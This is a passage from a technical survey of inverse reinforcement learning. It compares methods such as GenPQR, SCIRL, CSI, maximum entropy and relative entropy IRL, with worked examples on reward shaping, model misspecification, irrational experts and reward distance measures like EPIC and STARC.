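In practice, programs prevent infinite values by raising very small probabilities to a minimum that the researcher chooses. The size of the estimated reward can then depend largely on that minimum, as it does on the margin in SCIRL. In the two-state example with zero for "stay", if the expert heads for B 999 times in 1,000, the reward for moving from A should be 2 ln 999 = 13.8. With a minimum probability of 0.01, the value that van der Laan and colleagues use, the estimate is at most 2 ln 99 = 9.2, however much data there is.

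### The experiments

Van der Laan and colleagues adapted the simulated environment from the DeepPQR paper, with five continuous state variables, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The expert followed a softmax policy, and the true reward for the reference action was zero. They repeated every test 100 times.

In the comparison with DeepPQR, both methods used the same policy estimate from AIRL and the same normalisation.

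| Trajectories | Share of reference actions | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, DeepPQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's accuracy advantage is large when there are few examples of the reference action and almost disappears when there are many. GenPQR was also about 30% faster, partly because it needs no separate regression for the reward. The accuracy gain probably comes from the neural network, which shares information between actions. With a separate table entry for every state and action, transitions from other actions would provide no information about the reference action, and the two methods would give the same answer.

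A further test with 1,000 trajectories compared different methods for the two steps. Using an ordinary clone for the first step gave an error of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for AIRL. The choice of regression mattered even more. Replacing the neural network in the evaluation step with boosted decision trees raised the error to 1.07 with either policy estimate, which is worse than DeepPQR's 0.79. The raw log-probability had an error of 3.40, and AIRL's state-only reward had essentially no correlation with the true reward, which depended on the action.

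More actions widen the gap in error between DeepPQR and GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the number of reference actions in the data from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4 at 40 actions, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The last experiment used GenPQR's more general normalisation to combine two data sources. The first contained states and actions but no rewards, as before. The second contained states and noisy measurements of the reward earned there, but no actions. This could happen if one hospital database recorded treatments and another recorded only how patients fared. The second source gives the average reward in each state under the expert's own policy, which can serve as g(s), with μ equal to that policy. The experiment used 20 actions and 2,500 trajectories of behaviour.

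| Method | Trajectories with outcomes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPQR | None | 2.25 |
| GenPQR, reference action | None | 0.44 |
| GenPQR, both sources | 100 | 0.45 |
| GenPQR, both sources | 1,000 | 0.23 |
| GenPQR, both sources | 5,000 | 0.21 |
| GenPQR with the true policy and averages | – | 0.10 |

With 5,000 outcome trajectories, the combined method had less than half the error of GenPQR with a reference action and was more accurate in all 100 repetitions. The last row suggests that more than half of the remaining error came from estimating the policy and the average rewards.

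Combining sources replaces an assumption about a reference action with measured outcomes. But both groups must behave in the same way, and the measurements must be in units of the expert's temperature. The simulation met both conditions by design, whereas a health score would first need a factor to convert it to those units.

### When does the exact reward matter?

Comparing policies in the original environment doesn't require the normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, from any given starting state, the difference in value between two policies is the same under every reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Shaping adds the same amount to both policies' values, so it cancels out of the difference.

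In the two-state example, an agent starting in A can either move to B and stay there or remain in A forever. With the log-probability as the reward, the values of these two policies are −0.21 and −4.61. With a reward of zero for "stay" they are 4.39 and 0, and with the sum-of-zero reward they are 2.20 and −2.20. The difference is 4.39 each time, up to rounding. A clone's log-probabilities are therefore enough to rank policies or train a better one in the same MDP, but not to determine whether the expert would rather start in A or B, because shaping can add different amounts to the values of the two states.

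The choice of reward starts to matter when the transitions change. Suppose "move" stops working in A, so an agent in A stays there whatever it does, and consider an agent in B that maximises the learned reward.

| Reward | Value of staying in B | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for "stay" | 0 | −4.39 + 0.5 × 8.79 = 0 |
| Sum of zero in each state | 2.20 | −1.10 + 0.5 × 2.20 = 0 |
| State only | 8.79 | 4.39 |

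Under the reward that assigns zero to "stay", the agent is indifferent between staying in B and leaving. Leaving B gives a reward of −4.39, but the agent can then choose "move" at every step in A and receive 4.39 each time while remaining there. Under the other two rewards, it stays in B. If the expert's true reward was for being in B, an agent that breaks the tie by leaving loses half of the available value. The original demonstrations could not have revealed this problem.

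Shaping can do this damage even though Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it never changes the optimal policy in any MDP. As Cao and colleagues explain, that result applies to shaping terms that depend on the state where the agent actually lands. A learned reward r(s,a) instead contains an average over the next states under the old transitions. In the example, the 4.39 for "move" in A originally compensated for landing in B, and it should have disappeared when the move stopped working. Attaching the reward to the outcome would fix this, as it did for CSI, but only if the expert cares about outcomes and not about the effort of pressing a button.

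Even then, changing the discount factor causes problems because the shaping term contains γ. For an expert with a discount factor of 0.9, the predictions in the earlier table range from 61% to 98%, depending on the normalisation. Someone who uses recorded behaviour to predict how more patient people would act needs the right reward, or at least a true normalisation.

Hotz and Miller mention that if other people already live under the new conditions and behave as the expert would, their choices can be used to predict the expert's. Otherwise, it seems necessary to compute the best decisions under the new conditions, which requires a reward that remains correct when the conditions change.

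## What happens when the expert does not fit the model?

A learned reward can stay correct under new conditions only if the observer was right about how the expert chooses. The table lists what each method assumes. All six also assume the discount factor is known.

| Method | How the expert chooses | Deviations from the best action | Dynamics | Reward | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIRL | One best action per state | Each violates a margin and adds to the classification error | A model, a simulator or recorded transitions, unless the shortcut replaces them | Linear in state features | Every state, if the expert's policy is to be the only optimal one |
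| CSI | One best action per state | Each adds to the classification error | Recorded transitions | Anything the regression can represent | Transitions for actions the expert avoids |
| RCAL | One best action per state | Each violates a margin | Recorded transitions, preferably deterministic | Mostly zero | Transitions for actions the expert avoids |
| Maximum entropy, maximum likelihood | Softmax of soft Q-values | Random, independent from step to step | Known, simulated or learned | Linear in features, or a neural network | Enough to estimate feature totals |
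| Bayesian | Softmax of ordinary Q-values | Random, independent from step to step | Known | Whatever the prior favours | Can be sparse, because the prior fills gaps |
| GenPQR | Softmax of soft Q-values | Random, and every action has some probability | Recorded transitions | Must meet a stated normalisation | The states and actions to which the normalisation gives weight |

People do not exactly fit the standard models of the expert. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data simulated from these models.

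### Which errors are harmless?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a precise test. Let f be the observer's model of the expert and g the way the expert really behaves. Both turn a reward into a policy. An expert with reward R* follows the policy g(R*), and an observer with unlimited data returns some reward R_h that explains this policy under the model, so that

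f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if this equation always implies that R_h and R* are equivalent. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that g never produces a policy that f rules out, and that f would yield an equivalent reward if the expert did fit it.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for criterion (b). The stronger standard requires the rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

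The optimal-expert model fails even the weaker standard for every possible mismatch, because an observer using this model assumes that whatever actions the expert takes are optimal. If the expert's actions differ from the optimal ones for some reward, the observer infers a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

The softmax model with ordinary Q-values, which Bayesian methods use, does much better. It meets the weaker standard for any expert who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. For example, an expert who takes the best action 70% of the time, however much worse the other actions are, does not follow a softmax model, but the observer would still recover the right optimal policy.

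But this model meets the stronger standard only if the temperature is the sole error. Suppose the expert in the two-state example is more easily distracted in B, so that it chooses correctly 90% of the time in A and 80% in B. Under the true reward, a wrong choice loses 0.5 in either state. The observer, who assumes the same temperature in both states, estimates a loss of ln 9 = 2.20 in A and ln 4 = 1.39 in B. The best policy under these estimates is still correct, but an agent that cannot avoid all mistakes would give priority to avoiding them in A, even though mistakes in B are equally bad.

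The softmax model with soft Q-values also meets the stronger standard only when the error is in the temperature. Neither softmax model can safely replace the other. In the example with three routes, suppose the route that splits off at the start is 0.5 better than the other two. An expert with soft Q-values and temperature 1 still takes the shared stretch 55% of the time, because it leads to two good routes. An observer who assumes ordinary Q-values concludes that the shared stretch is better by 0.19.

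### Small errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

All of these results assume that the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that any error in either can change which policies are optimal, but they expected the optimal policies to stay similar if the error was small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is not guaranteed.

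They measure the size of the error with a distance between rewards that ignores harmless differences. For each of the two rewards, they find the shortest reward that can be reached by shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. They then scale both results to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The final distance is 0 if the original rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A constant reward is at distance 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies.

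If either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned and the true reward can provably be 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it. The guarantee is therefore no better than for a method that always returns a constant reward.

This can happen with an investment. In the two-state example, suppose each step that lands in B costs the expert an extra 1,000 and each step that begins in B pays an extra 2,000. With a discount factor of 0.5, the cost and the discounted payment cancel, so the expert behaves as before and, at temperature 1, goes to B 62% of the time. Now suppose the observer knows about these payments but assumes a discount factor of 0.51. The observer then calculates that the expert gains 20 from the investment each time. Because the expert still goes to B only 62% of the time, the observer infers that the expert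 dislikes B for some other reason, and estimates d, the underlying reward of B minus that of A, as −38 instead of 1.

An agent that plans with this reward and the correct discount factor goes to A, but with a discount factor of 0.51 it goes to B, because the two errors cancel. The error in the reward matters when someone plans with a different discount factor or uses the reward to find out what the expert wants.

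Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. A bet that wins 1,000 half the time and loses 1,000 otherwise is worth nothing to a risk-neutral expert. An observer who believes that it wins 51% of the time values it at 20, and has to explain the expert's indifference by a hidden dislike of betting worth 20. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that an error about which actions were available is catastrophic in some cases.

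The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible rewards, and the example needed payments a thousand times larger than the reward of interest. With payments of 25 and 50 instead, the estimate of d is 0, which is still wrong but not reversed. If the reward depends only on the state and there is no investment, an observer who assumes 0.6 instead of 0.5 estimates d at 0.83 instead of 1, an unimportant error. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards to avoid the bad cases, but they point out that the true reward must still be among the candidates.

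The model's discount factor could easily be wrong, because studies of how people discount the future produce a wide range of estimates. Much evidence also suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that the same delay matters more when it comes sooner, and in that case no single discount factor is right. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of an expert who discounts this way generally does not contain enough information to identify the optimal policy.

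### Small errors in the behaviour

Even with the right discount factor and dynamics, a small change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. In the two-state example, the expert heads for B 50.5% of the time when d = 0.04 and 49.5% of the time when d = −0.04. The two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but the policies differ by one percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that something like this happens with every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

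The problem arises for experts who are nearly indifferent. The theorem also covers reward vectors of a fixed length, but these can still be almost constant, as the discussion of SCIRL's bound showed. A minimum length would have to apply to the reward left after removing the part that makes no difference.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan were more hopeful in 2022. They found that small, carefully constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but that this error is at most proportional to the error in the model if the likelihood is sufficiently curved as a function of the reward. They checked this on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear when the curvature condition holds, and that the ordinary distance between reward vectors can be tiny even when the rewards are opposites.

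The two results are compatible. Near d = 0, an error of one percentage point in the choice frequency moves the estimate of d by only 0.08. That is a small error by the ordinary measure, but it can turn a true value of 0.04 into an estimate of −0.04, which reverses the preference. Which measure matters depends on how much the reversal would harm the expert, and the harm is small if the expert barely cares about the difference between A and B.

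### One systematic mistake

Suppose the expert in the two-state example wants to be in B but puts off going there. In A it chooses "stay" nine times in ten, and once in B it stays there. Staying in A is a mistake by the expert's own standards, and unlike random error, it is always in the same direction.

A recording has ten choices in A, the last of which is "move". It then continues for ten more choices in B, all "stay". The table shows the estimates of d for a reward that depends only on the state. SCIRL uses exact feature expectations and λ = 0.1, and the softmax expert has a temperature of 1.

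| Recording | Choices leading to B | SCIRL | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten choices in A | 1 of 10 | −1.1 | −4.39 |
| Ten in A, then ten in B | 11 of 20 | 1.1 | 0.40 |

Both methods' estimates wrongly indicate that the expert prefers A on the shorter recording, but have the correct sign on the longer one. With a light penalty on the weights, SCIRL in effect takes a majority vote, and the classifier's margin sets the size of its estimate. That estimate jumps from −1.1 to 1.1, with no indication that the vote was close. The maximum likelihood estimate changes gradually, and its value of 0.40 on the longer recording at least suggests a weak preference. But on the shorter recording it is further off than SCIRL's, and it would be more extreme still if the expert repeated the mistake more consistently.

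A mistake that traps the expert in one state is especially harmful because the expert repeats it, and those repetitions make up much of the data. This expert spends most of its early steps in A because it keeps failing to leave.

The outcome also depends on how flexible the reward is. If it can take a separate value for each action in each state, the observer doesn't have to weigh the choices in A against those in B. CSI then treats the expert's mistake as a preference and learns that "stay" is the right action in A, as does the log-probability method. An agent that optimises either reward never leaves A, so it does worse than the expert, who does eventually move. A less flexible reward can average out the mistake if it is rare enough.

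An observer who knew that the expert chooses "stay" in A nine times in ten, whatever it wants, would learn nothing about d from those choices. The observer would infer d only from the choices in B, which all favour B.

### Can the observer learn the mistakes too?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot infer both the reward and the expert's irrationality from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an expert by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the expert's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

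For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects them. Take the original expert, who moves to B and stays there. At least four pairs fit:

- a perfect planner with the reward (0, 1)
- a planner that always does the worst thing by its own standards, with the reward (0, −1)
- a planner that follows a fixed habit whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else

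The reward in the last pair restates the policy, as CSI's did. Watching the expert in other environments does not help here, though it narrowed down the rewards when we knew how the expert chose its actions. If somebody swaps the controls, the perfect planner rewarded for reaching B and the perverse planner penalized for reaching B both adapt and still go to B.

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about corrupted rewards to show how much harm this can do. If an agent knows nothing about the reward, then whatever policy it chooses, there is some reward for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall. In the two-state example, where each action's reward is between −1 and 1, the worst possible shortfall is 4, so some reward leaves the agent at least 2 short.

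The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Scientists do this all the time when many theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and argue as follows:

1. Any program that describes a planner and a reward becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply one to the other. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
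2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce the habit planner with a reward of zero, or the short-sighted planner with a reward for whatever the expert does. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A few lines also suffice to reverse the sign of a reward and make the planner do the opposite. A sensible explanation and its exact reverse are therefore about equally simple.

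They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment they discuss, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include such facts. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person's judgement can change depending on the order of the questions.

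The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claims to languages in which the simple operations above have short programs, which seems reasonable. The third step holds even without the conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself because a reward with the wrong sign is the worst possible answer.

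### Replies to the argument

The argument shows that a good fit cannot justify the choice of planner, because other planners fit just as well with other rewards. It does not show that inverse reinforcement learning is hopeless, since every method in the table at the start of this section avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and how irrational they are, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. They hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough to determine the rest from data.

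One way to add assumptions is to list a few plausible biases and use the data to infer which ones the expert has. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who used Bayesian inference to identify short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting jointly with the preferences. This works only if the list contains the expert's actual bias.

Another approach is to watch the expert on tasks where the reward is already known. Suppose an experimenter knows that the expert in the two-state example wants to reach B, but sees it stay in A nine times in ten. The delay must then come from the planner, and the experimenter can allow for it when inferring the reward in a new task. This also rules out the perverse planner, because the sign of the reward is known in the training tasks. The approach works only if the expert has the same bias in both kinds of task, which data from the new task cannot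 confirm.

Other kinds of feedback can also help. Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other data, and cite work that adds people's stated preferences. An expert who says "I meant to leave earlier" gives the observer information that ten more recordings would not. But speaking is behaviour too, so the observer must again make an assumption, here that people know and report what they want.

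In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program can learn the planner from data. They replaced the planner with a neural network that can imitate many ways of planning. One version trained the network on tasks with known rewards and then used it to infer unknown ones. The other had no such tasks, so it started the network close to a rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was smaller than the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact planner. Better networks could make the gain exceed the loss, but the method would still need either tasks with known rewards or a starting point close to a rational planner.

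In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied what an observer gains from modelling the expert correctly. They created different kinds of irrational expert by altering parts of the Bellman equation, for example to make the expert short-sighted or too optimistic. An observer who treated a systematically biased expert as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one who ignored the demonstrations and relied on the prior. With the correct model, however, an observer could learn more about the reward from an irrational expert than from a rational one.

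In one of their examples, a person stands near a hole, with two prizes of different value in opposite directions, and going for either prize risks a fall. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so this choice reveals nothing about the prizes. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism learns from a single step which prize the person prefers, but one who assumes rationality may instead conclude that the person doesn't mind falling into the hole.

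The benefit is real but depends on conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulation. In a simulation, the experimenter has programmed the bias and can give the observer the exact model. The loss from a wrong model can occur outside simulations too.

### Limiting the size of the mistakes

A less demanding approach is to say only how bad the expert's behaviour might be, without describing its mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator k, the researcher declares a limit ε_k. A candidate reward is feasible if, under that reward,

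best possible return − return of demonstrator k ≤ ε_k for every k

Returns are discounted and multiplied by 1−γ, and the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. Adding the state values as extra unknowns makes the condition linear in the reward, so a standard solver can find feasible rewards. Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of feasible rewards or leaves it unchanged.

In the two-state example, the reward can be written as (1−w, w), where the true value is w = 1. Under the true reward, the expert who puts off leaving A falls short by 0.41, so the limit must be at least 0.41 to admit that reward. Every w between 0 and 1 is then feasible, which is disappointing but better than the confident answer of −4.39. Adding a demonstrator who heads for B nine times in ten and has a limit of 0.05 leaves only w of about 0.44 or more, which rules out any strong preference for A.

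The constant reward, w = 0.5, is still feasible, so Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximises the demonstrators' average advantage over a poor baseline policy. If the baseline chooses at random, this selects w = 1, the true reward. With ten choices in A from each of these two demonstrators, half of all the choices lead to B, so maximum likelihood with one temperature returns d = 0. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the feasible-set method also used information about which demonstrator was better. With a separate temperature for each demonstrator, maximum likelihood would favour B too.

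The limits have to be large enough. If the researcher overrates the better demonstrator and sets a limit of 0.01, only values of w between about 0.49 and 0.60 are feasible, which excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right limits are often unknown. They suggest starting with large limits and tightening them while checking how robust the results are.

Two proven guarantees both require the limits to be large enough. The ideal policy is close to optimal under every feasible reward if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally and has small limits. It can also be close to optimal when every demonstrator is poor, if their different strengths together expose each seriously mistaken reward.

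Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, a different one each time. They compared their method with maximum entropy on 20 random maps, using 100 recordings from each demonstrator. The scores measure how far the ideal policy falls short of the best policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

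| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improves in the test with different portals because it pools the data. At any entrance, only one demonstrator in 20 uses the portal. If all of them pass it equally often, a softmax model with temperature 1 must assign walking past a value ln 19, or about 2.94, higher than taking the shortcut. Adding demonstrators with the same blind spots does not correct this error. The feasible-set method instead requires each demonstrator's whole route to be reasonably good, including the route that uses the shortcut.

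A weakness of the score is that a constant reward would get a perfect 0. The rule for choosing among feasible rewards guards against this, and another experiment used a measure on which a constant reward cannot score well. Five demonstrators could each use only one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model learned to score their responses. It ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant reward.

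## How do the methods perform against each other and against alternatives?

Which method looks best depends partly on the score used. A constant reward would have received a perfect score in the portal test, even though an agent trained on it could behave in any way. Researchers use several other scores, but each can miss something.

### What each measure can miss

The most common test trains a policy on the learned reward and scores that policy under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it can give a good reward a low score if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it. This may have happened to SCIRL when LSPI did not converge. The method can also overrate a bad reward whose faults don't show in the test environment. In their example, a learned reward ranks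 the best of three states first but reverses the other two, so the agent behaves perfectly until the best state becomes unreachable, and then goes to the worst one.

Retraining in changed dynamics catches these faults only when the chosen change exposes them, and the result still depends on the optimiser. Checking whether the expert is optimal under the learned reward does not require the true reward, but a constant reward passes that check.

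When the expert is a person, the true reward is unknown, so researchers often hold back some of the demonstrations and test how well a method predicts them, either by counting correct actions or by computing their likelihood. This test cannot distinguish between rewards that explain the same behaviour. If the expert heads for B nine times in ten, every reward that explains this has the same average log-likelihood of −0.33 per choice, and so does a clone that has no reward. The held-out choices also come only from states the expert visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot acts on its own, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it meets.

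A harder test of a model of human experts is to predict what they will do after a real change. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such experiments are expensive, and most papers on inverse reinforcement learning use simulated experts.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

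With a simulated expert, one can compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,U,X′) − R(s,U,X′) − γR(X,U,X′) ]

where X and X′ are random states and U is a random action, all independent. Any shaping term cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

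Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also take account of the environment's transition probabilities. One version replaces each reward with

E[ R(s,a,s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′) ]

for some fixed policy π, such as random choice, where the average is over the next state. It then scales both results to length 1 and halves the distance between them, as Skalse and Abate did in their study of wrong discount factors.

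CSI's reward in the two-state example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The original version gives a reward of 0.25 for the expert's action in each state and −0.75 for the other action. The version repaired by regression gives 0.25 for landing in B and −0.75 for landing in A.

| Measure | Reward for the action | Reward for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's actions predicted | 100% | 100% |
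| Expert optimal under the learned reward | Yes | Yes |
| True return from A (best possible: 1) | 1 | 1 |
| EPIC, original transitions only | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC, every combination of state, action and next state | 0.71 | 0 |
| STARC, original controls | 0 | 0 |
| STARC, swapped controls | 1 | 0 |
| True return from A after retraining with swapped controls | 0 | 1 |

Five of the eight lines give both rewards a perfect score, although one of the rewards is useless once the controls are swapped. EPIC detects this difference only if the coverage distribution includes transitions that are impossible in the original environment, and STARC detects it only if the researcher knows which new environment to test.

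*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC, by including impossible transitions, evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values may be inaccurate. This objection is reasonable if the environment will stay the same, but if it may change, the test should detect those inaccuracies.

Both distances come with guarantees about regret, the true reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. For EPIC, the regret of the learned reward's optimal policy is at most

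16K ‖R‖₂ D / (1−γ)

where D is the distance and K measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution does. For the reward that depends on the action, with all eight combinations in the coverage distribution, this comes to more than 100, although no policy in the example can lose more than 1. Skalse and colleagues prove stronger results for STARC. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret for any pair of policies, not only optimal ones, and a large distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is large. They show that EPIC lacks both properties.

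Outside simulations, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that the methods are more likely to be right if they agree. Agreement is weak evidence when the methods share an assumption. For example, two softmax methods with the same wrong discount factor could agree closely on the wrong reward.

### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

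Early tests of SCIRL and CSI compared them mainly with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Boularias, Kober and Peters (*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2011) designed this method for problems where the transition probabilities are unknown and repeatedly solving the forward problem would take too much data.

The method starts from a baseline policy, such as random choice, which produces each path ζ with probability P₀(ζ). Among all the distributions whose average feature totals are within a set tolerance of the expert's, it looks for the one closest to P₀ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. The solution is

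P(ζ) = P₀(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where f(ζ) is now the discounted feature total along the path, and θ and Z have the same roles as in the maximum entropy model. The method takes the baseline's paths and makes the rewarding ones more probable.

As in other likelihood methods, the gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the model's, here with a small correction for the tolerance. The difference lies in how the program estimates the model's totals. It takes N recorded trajectories from the baseline policy and computes a weighted average:

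Σ_j exp(θ·f(ζ_j)) f(ζ_j) / Σ_j exp(θ·f(ζ_j))

If the recordings come from another policy, each weight also includes the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the recorded actions. The transition probabilities cancel out of that ratio, so the program does not need them. It can reuse the same recordings at every step, so it does not have to solve the forward problem inside the loop.

Reweighting can only use trajectories that were recorded. If reaching a goal takes ten correct choices between two actions, only about one random trajectory in 1,000 gets there. If every recorded trajectory's total for some feature is below the expert's by more than the tolerance, the weight on that feature grows without limit. This may be why the method did worse than SCIRL on the mountain car, where its random trajectories were short.

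The relative entropy method also shares a flaw with the original maximum entropy model. With a random baseline and no tolerance, each path has the same probability under both models, so both treat a lucky outcome as if the expert had chosen it.

Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, using ten demonstrations. It performed almost as well as the expert, and so did maximum entropy with a transition model learned from data. Behavioral cloning, which copied the expert's action in the nearest recorded states, needed about 100 demonstrations to do as well. On a 50 × 50 grid, relative entropy learned a reward close to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories. Maximum entropy failed there because its learned transition model was inaccurate, and it missed the reward at the goal.

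The experiments used the true transition probabilities to optimise every learned reward, so that the scores would not depend on a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. This makes it easier to compare the inverse methods with each other, but it gives them all an advantage over the cloned policy.

### Is it worth estimating a reward?

Piot and colleagues put this question in the title of their 2013 study and began with error bounds. Let V^C be the value function of a clone that disagrees with the expert in a share ε_c of the expert's states. Under any reward R, including the unknown true one,

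E[ V^E(s) − V^C(s) ] ≤ 2C‖R‖∞ ε_c / (1−γ)²

The coefficient C equals 1 if the average and the classification error are both taken over the expert's long-run state distribution. The proof adds up the clone's mistakes along the expert's path. The discounted number of mistakes is ε_c/(1−γ), and each lowers the value by at most 2‖R‖∞/(1−γ), the largest possible difference between two values.

In the same notation, they give SCIRL's bound as

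E[ V*(s) − V^E(s) ] ≤ C_f/(1−γ) · ( ε_Q + 2‖R‖∞ ε_c/(1−γ) )

where R is now the learned reward. The part due to classification is the same as for cloning, except that it is multiplied by C_f, which is at least 1 and may be much larger. SCIRL also has the error ε_Q from estimating feature expectations. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and a classification error of 5%, the cloning bound is 10. In its most favourable case, SCIRL's bound is also 10 in this form, or 9 in the slightly sharper form given earlier.

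Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. But the two bounds limit different quantities. The cloning bound limits how much true reward the clone loses, which is what a user cares about. SCIRL's bound limits how far the expert is from optimal under the *learned* reward, so it can't be used to predict how well an agent trained on that reward will do. The comparison therefore shows that cloning has the more useful guarantee, but not that it performs better.

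### The experiments on 100 random problems

Piot and colleagues got a different result in experiments on 100 Garnets, which are randomly generated MDPs. They later used a more structured form of Garnet to test RCAL. Each of the 100 had 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action, and the discount factor was 0.99. The methods learned from a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. The relative entropy method also received 50 random trajectories of ten steps each. Piot and colleagues repeated the test with 100 data sets for each problem and trajectory length. The score was the share of the expert's value that the learner lost under the true reward, averaged equally over all states.

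They ran the experiment with three kinds of true reward. They then repeated it with 50 new sets of transition probabilities for each problem, keeping the same possible next states.

| True reward | Original dynamics | Perturbed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: a random value for every state and action | Cloning best as the data increase | Cloning still best |
| Sparse: zero for at least 98% of state–action pairs | SCIRL and relative entropy ahead | With enough data, both beat even a perfect clone |
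| State only: a random value for every state | SCIRL and relative entropy further ahead | Both beat a perfect clone with less data |

The perfect clone in the last column is the expert's original policy, applied unchanged to the new dynamics. Its performance is the best that could be expected from a method that only copies the expert.

Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead the expert has to look. With a dense reward, the best action depends mostly on its immediate reward. In a state with seven actions, the best immediate reward averages about 1.35, so a clone that is right in most states collects most of the available reward, and a mistake does little lasting damage. An inverse method has to estimate several hundred separate rewards from one trajectory. SCIRL was probably at a further disadvantage because they used its original version, whose rewards depend only on the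 state and cannot represent rewards that differ between actions.

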